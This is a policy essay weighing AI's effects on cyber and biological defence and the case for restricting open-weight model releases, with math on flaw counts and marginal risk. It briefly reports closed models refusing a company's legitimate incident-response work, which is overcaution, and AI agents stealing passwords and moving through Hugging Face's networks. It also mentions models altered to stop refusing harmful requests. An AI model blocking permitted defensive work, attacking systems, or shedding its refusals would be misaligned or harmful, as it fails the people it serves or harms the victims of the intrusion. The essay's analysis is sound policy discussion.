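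Agents give defenders some new opportunities. They generate a lot of conspicuous activity and try whatever they find, so they are likely to fall for decoys. Symantec learned how one attack tool worked because the tool's operators could not tell a decoy from a real model. A company can also plant a fake password inside its own network. No employee has any reason to use it, so anyone who tries it is almost certainly an intruder.

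Defenders can also use models to search their own code, sort alerts or attack their own network before someone else does. As an early example, Bernardi and colleagues cite the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, which expected AI to become good at finding flaws and invested in hardening infrastructure before it did. A small clinic without the staff to act on the results is probably better served by a supplier that runs its systems securely.

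### Whether defenders gain in the long run

Better models may plausibly come to favour defenders in cybersecurity. A software maker has the source code, the design documents and the people who wrote the program, while an attacker often has only the finished product. The maker can also search a new version for flaws and fix them before release, so that they never reach users and even an attacker with an equally good model cannot exploit them.

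Early access to better models, as in Project Glasswing, could add to this advantage. Bernardi and colleagues suggest the balance could shift towards defence if the best models find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them.

The number of flaws in a program should fall if better models help its maker find and fix them. Suppose new code adds 100 flaws a month and the maker finds and fixes 5% of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 2,000, where additions and repairs balance. If better models raise the share fixed each month to 20%, the number settles at 500. The gain is smaller if programmers also use AI to write more code and check it less carefully.

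The weak premise is that users install the fixes. The average number of repaired flaws that are still open on users' systems is:

N = λ × W

Here λ is the number of fixes released per month and W is the average number of months users take to install one. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month in 2025 and nearly 1,100 in November 2026. If its customers took two months on average and the November rate continued, the number of flaws across its products with a fix released but not yet installed would rise from about 200 to nearly 2,200. The figure for any one machine is much lower, because no single customer uses all those products and one update often contains many fixes, but it would also rise about elevenfold.

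Users who install updates within a day benefit from every flaw the maker finds. Those who take months may be worse off for a while, because attackers learn from the fixes about flaws they might never have found. The added risk lasts until the maker has worked through the old flaws and the number of fixes falls again, or indefinitely for a system that nobody updates.

So the long-run advantage goes first to people whose phones, browsers and other software update themselves. Makers could extend it to more users by supporting products for longer and designing updates that do not interrupt a factory or a hospital ward. They could also write more code in programming languages that prevent whole classes of flaws, so that those flaws never need fixing. None of this protects against stolen passwords, where having the source code gives the maker no advantage.

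Biology has no comparable argument yet. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which summarises the RAND study that found an advantage for the attacker, names only one factor on the defenders' side: governments, companies and universities have more money and equipment and can work in the open, while an attacker has to work in secret. Cheaper biotechnology and better models could reduce the defenders' advantage. Gronvall would therefore put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would be worth having even without an attack because they would also help in a natural pandemic.

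## Whether to restrict further releases of weights

Vaccines take years to develop, and many schools and clinics may never have the staff to maintain their networks well. Some people therefore want to stop developers from publishing the weights of the most capable new models, at least until defences are stronger. Models that people have already downloaded would stay in use.

### The case for restriction

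The argument has three premises:

1. Publishing the next model would add to the risk that existing models and tools already create.
2. Nobody can undo the release.
3. Governments can enforce a limit.

Few people dispute premise 2, and even the companies that campaign for open weights accept it. The argument therefore depends on the other two.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend a strong form of restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper Toner criticised. They want governments to treat AI capable of mass harm much as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to keep it from terrorists. If a developer published the weights of such a model, terrorists could obtain them too.

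In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because a ban would not stop criminals from using them. He wants to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but the tests would achieve little if its developer could release it anyway. The proposal could therefore block some releases while allowing most.

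Amodei thinks tests should settle whether open-weight models add risk. He worries most about biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. The 2025 laboratory trial found no such ability, but the models it tested are now old.

### What marginal risk measures

Premise 1 is a claim about marginal risk. Let R(S) be the harm we expect over a given period when people can use a set S of models and other tools. The marginal risk of publishing a model m is:

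M = R(S + m) − R(S)

The set S must include everything an attacker could use instead, such as older open-weight models, closed models reached through fraudulent accounts, and hired experts. A model that answers a dangerous question adds little if an older one answers it just as well. M can also be negative if the new model helps defenders prevent more harm than it helps attackers cause.

Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to release a single model. But small increases in risk add up over a series of releases, so a rule that allows every release with a small marginal risk sets no limit on the total.

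Imprecise tests make this worse. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss scored only a few points higher in biology than DeepSeek R1, a gap that many tests could not distinguish from chance. Suppose a test can reliably detect only differences of ten points or more, and each new model scores four points higher than the last. Every developer could honestly report no clear difference from the previous model, even though the fifth new model would score 20 points above the original.

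A government could address this by also comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight models of January 2026, and deciding in advance how much total risk it will accept. This comparison would show when successive releases have together exceeded that limit, but not how much risk blocking the latest model would prevent, because the earlier ones would still be available.

Competition between developers also makes it hard to judge a release by the risk it adds. Suppose two developers finish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can say that its own release adds almost no risk because the other will publish anyway. If both release their models for that reason, together they add all the risk that would have been avoided if neither had.

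If the second developer would publish only later, the first release adds the harm done in the meantime:

M = h × Δt

Here h is the yearly harm from the capability and Δt is how much earlier attackers get it. If a capability causes $6 billion of damage a year, publishing it four months early adds $2 billion of damage. Premise 1 can therefore be true even when a rival is only months behind, but the benefit of holding a model back is limited to those months.

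### The companies' letter

The best-known statement against restriction is an open letter of 24 July 2026. It appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. CBS News later reported more than 70 signatories, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, counts more than 270 by 3 August.

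The companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and because many outside researchers can examine an open-weight model and find its weaknesses. They also argue that if everyone depended on a few closed models, one breach or hidden fault could affect many users. In the letter, they ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

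Outside researchers benefit from open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, as saying that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. But when researchers develop a better safeguard, it protects only the copies whose users install it. An attacker can keep the old version or download one that someone has altered to stop refusing harmful requests.

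Amodei replied that open weights may just as easily favor attackers as defenders. Neither he nor the companies measured which side benefits more, and the answer probably differs by field. A software maker can use a published model to find and fix flaws before release. Hospitals get no comparable benefit from a model that knows more virology. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also much more dangerous with pandemics than with cyberattacks, because the first case could kill millions of people.

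The positions also match commercial interests fairly well. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Many sell chips, cloud services or software, which become more attractive when good models are cheap. Anthropic would gain if open-weight competitors disappeared, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, but they signed after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

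### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face is the best example of a defender that needed an open-weight model. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents stole passwords and moved through several of its internal networks. To find out what they had done, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Closed models blocked its requests, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate.

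Hugging Face first tried closed models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable, as Fortune (2026) reports. The work involved sending them real attack commands and exploit code, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used GLM-5.2 to do in hours what would usually take days, without any stolen password or other sensitive data leaving its systems.

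Hugging Face did not know at the time which model the attacker had used. OpenAI later disclosed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A ban on open weights would therefore not have prevented this attack and would have slowed the response.

Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Developers could vet investigators and exempt them from the filters, but investigators would have to enrol before an attack, and sensitive data would still have to leave the victim's systems. The company also managed with a model several months behind the best closed ones. Its experience is therefore a good reason to keep existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones, legal and usable, but a weaker reason to release more capable ones. Defenders may still come to need those as attackers get better tools.

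### The cost of enforcement and the case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, object mainly to what enforcement would require. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they consider a government intervention more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, the more of three features it has: restricting activity before any harm has occurred, burdening people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal process of making law. A ban on publishing weights would have the first two, and a ban imposed by executive order would have all three.

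Kapoor and Narayanan also expect demands for restriction to escalate. Chip controls may keep a capability scarce for a few months. To keep it scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones, and eventually license each release. They therefore ask advocates of restriction where they would stop. Amodei's plan to test only the most capable models is a partial answer, but someone would still have to decide where to set the threshold and when to raise it.

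Their historical examples support them to different degrees. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This history shows how much people can lose when a government restricts a useful tool, but encryption mainly protects people, while a model that writes exploits can directly help someone attack them.

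Fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash, are a closer comparison. They have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained the most because they had better access to the software they were testing. But the user of a fuzzer still has to build the exploit, and building exploits is where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of other models. So the precedent is more reassuring about models that find flaws than about models that exploit them.

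Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For cybersecurity, they suggest security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws in more kinds of software. For biology, they suggest screening DNA orders and having trusted experts look for gaps in the controls.

They admit that the American government has been slow to build resilience, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is a serious weakness in their alternative, which protects no one unless it is carried out. They answer that non-proliferation is brittle because, if it is the main defence, one breakthrough that makes training much cheaper could defeat it. That is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but not against a delay that has few drawbacks while the defences are being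 built. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Advocates of restriction often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but published weights lack the physical bottleneck that bombs have. Each bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large facilities that inspectors can look for. Once a developer publishes weights, copying the file costs almost nothing, and one copy can supply the whole world.

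The closest counterpart to a uranium enrichment plant is the training of a model, which happens before its weights are released. Few companies can train a frontier model, and they need thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power. A government can identify these companies and their suppliers, but it can't identify everyone who downloads the weights.

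This bottleneck eases as training gets cheaper, which is why Toner compared AI to an imaginary bomb that needs less and less uranium. Limiting training can therefore delay a given capability but cannot keep it scarce permanently.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the nuclear regime also required, among other things, an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, countries kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The equivalent for AI would be to withhold a model's weights but sell access to it through a controlled interface. That would satisfy many customers, but not organisations that have to keep their data on their own machines.

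### American, European and British measures

The United States has no law against publishing weights. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. The government has much more power over closed models, as the export directive of June 2026 showed. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreigner use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, which nobody can do with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3.

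In August the White House showed developers a framework for voluntary tests before release. It covers closed American models with leading hacking abilities and excludes American open-weight models, although these might have to be tested later if they make a large advance, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, since closed models are the ones a developer can still repair or withdraw after a mistake. It matters less while the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, because the framework doesn't cover those either.

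American action against Chinese developers has mostly been indirect. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of them on its Entity List on the grounds of distillation. American companies need a licence to supply organisations on that list, so listing a developer could hinder its future work but would not remove the models it has already published.

A November rule on chips may have more effect. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that suppliers will need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and training is a much better chokepoint than published weights. But the rule does not distinguish dangerous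 models from harmless ones, and it can affect only models that developers have yet to train.

European regulators have more formal power over open-weight models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts open-source developers from some duties unless their model poses systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, which the largest Chinese training runs exceed. Developers who offer these models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine developers who refuse. Existing copies would still stay in use after a withdrawal.

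*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British think tank RUSI, proposes a measure that would work after release. It calls on the government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. These powers let police and intelligence agencies obtain data and, with authorisation, intercept communications. Investigators can ask a closed model's developer for records of a suspect's use, but if the suspect ran a private copy of an open-weight model, the only records may be on the suspect's own computer or with a hosting company.

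RUSI notes that most documented criminal use has involved closed models. This may partly be because their developers can see and report misuse. The attack servers that Check Point described in November mostly ran Chinese models, so there may be little time left to prepare. Clearer powers would help police identify attackers and might deter some, without limiting what anyone may publish.

### Whether China will limit releases

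Since the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, premise 3 depends largely on the Chinese government. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the government could stop companies from publishing weights. It has had good reasons not to, because open releases have brought Chinese companies customers and prestige abroad, and they let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the best domestic models.

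Cheung and Wang quote an engineer at Z.AI who thinks publishing weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China's security with them, and the United States already has stronger models. This may be a fair judgement of the danger to the Chinese state, but it is much less reassuring for a clinic or a school, because a criminal can use a model to attack one for a few dollars.

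Chinese experts have proposed controls that vary with how dangerous a model is. At a meeting of the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers: registration for basic models, security assessments and export controls for frontier ones, and little or no open release for technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the condition about finding flaws would cover almost every good programming model.

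The export rules that China proposed in October are a step towards such tiers. According to ChinaTalk, companies already have to register certain transfers abroad while the government prepares the final version. A large or highly ranked model would later need a licence. A model can count as world-leading by entering the global top ten on a single measure, even one unrelated to danger, such as how often people use it. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson cited misuse against critical infrastructure as one reason for the proposal, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

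China's draft export rules may still allow most releases. They offer automatic licences for some exports of open-source AI and don't cover access through apps and online interfaces. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is letting open models flow for now but making clear that it can stop them. The consultation ran until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*), so companies have had little time to learn how officials will apply the final rules.

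Some companies have already changed what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba presented its latest flagship model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before releasing them. Moonshot's change may partly explain why its Kimi K3.1 Pro failed at the first step of Hacktron's test. If so, the failure is evidence of restraint as well as of a lag.

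It is too early to call this a lasting policy. Alibaba also withheld the weights of a leading model earlier in the year, probably for business reasons, and then went back to publishing them. Users can retrain a model once they have its weights, so reduced hacking skill may not last either. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing attack material from training a good compromise but says no method can eliminate the risk.

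### Talks between the United States and China

If only one country restricts releases, developers elsewhere can still publish weights. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because a pandemic would threaten China too.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have announced no limit on open weights. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to hold a dialogue by November. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). They also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's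 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this.

Other disputes could make an agreement harder to reach. China's Foreign Ministry said the American chip rule violated understandings between the two countries, and it promised countermeasures. The United States may therefore have to choose between using the chip supply to press Chinese developers and asking Beijing to cooperate on what those developers publish.

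An agreement would also have to cover nearly every capable developer. Suppose six companies could publish a model with a dangerous capability, and each has a 50% chance of doing so within a year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them publishes is under 2% (0.5^6). If an agreement reliably stops three of them, that chance rises to only about 13%, and if it stops five, to 50%. Such an agreement is much easier to reach while only a few companies can train these models.
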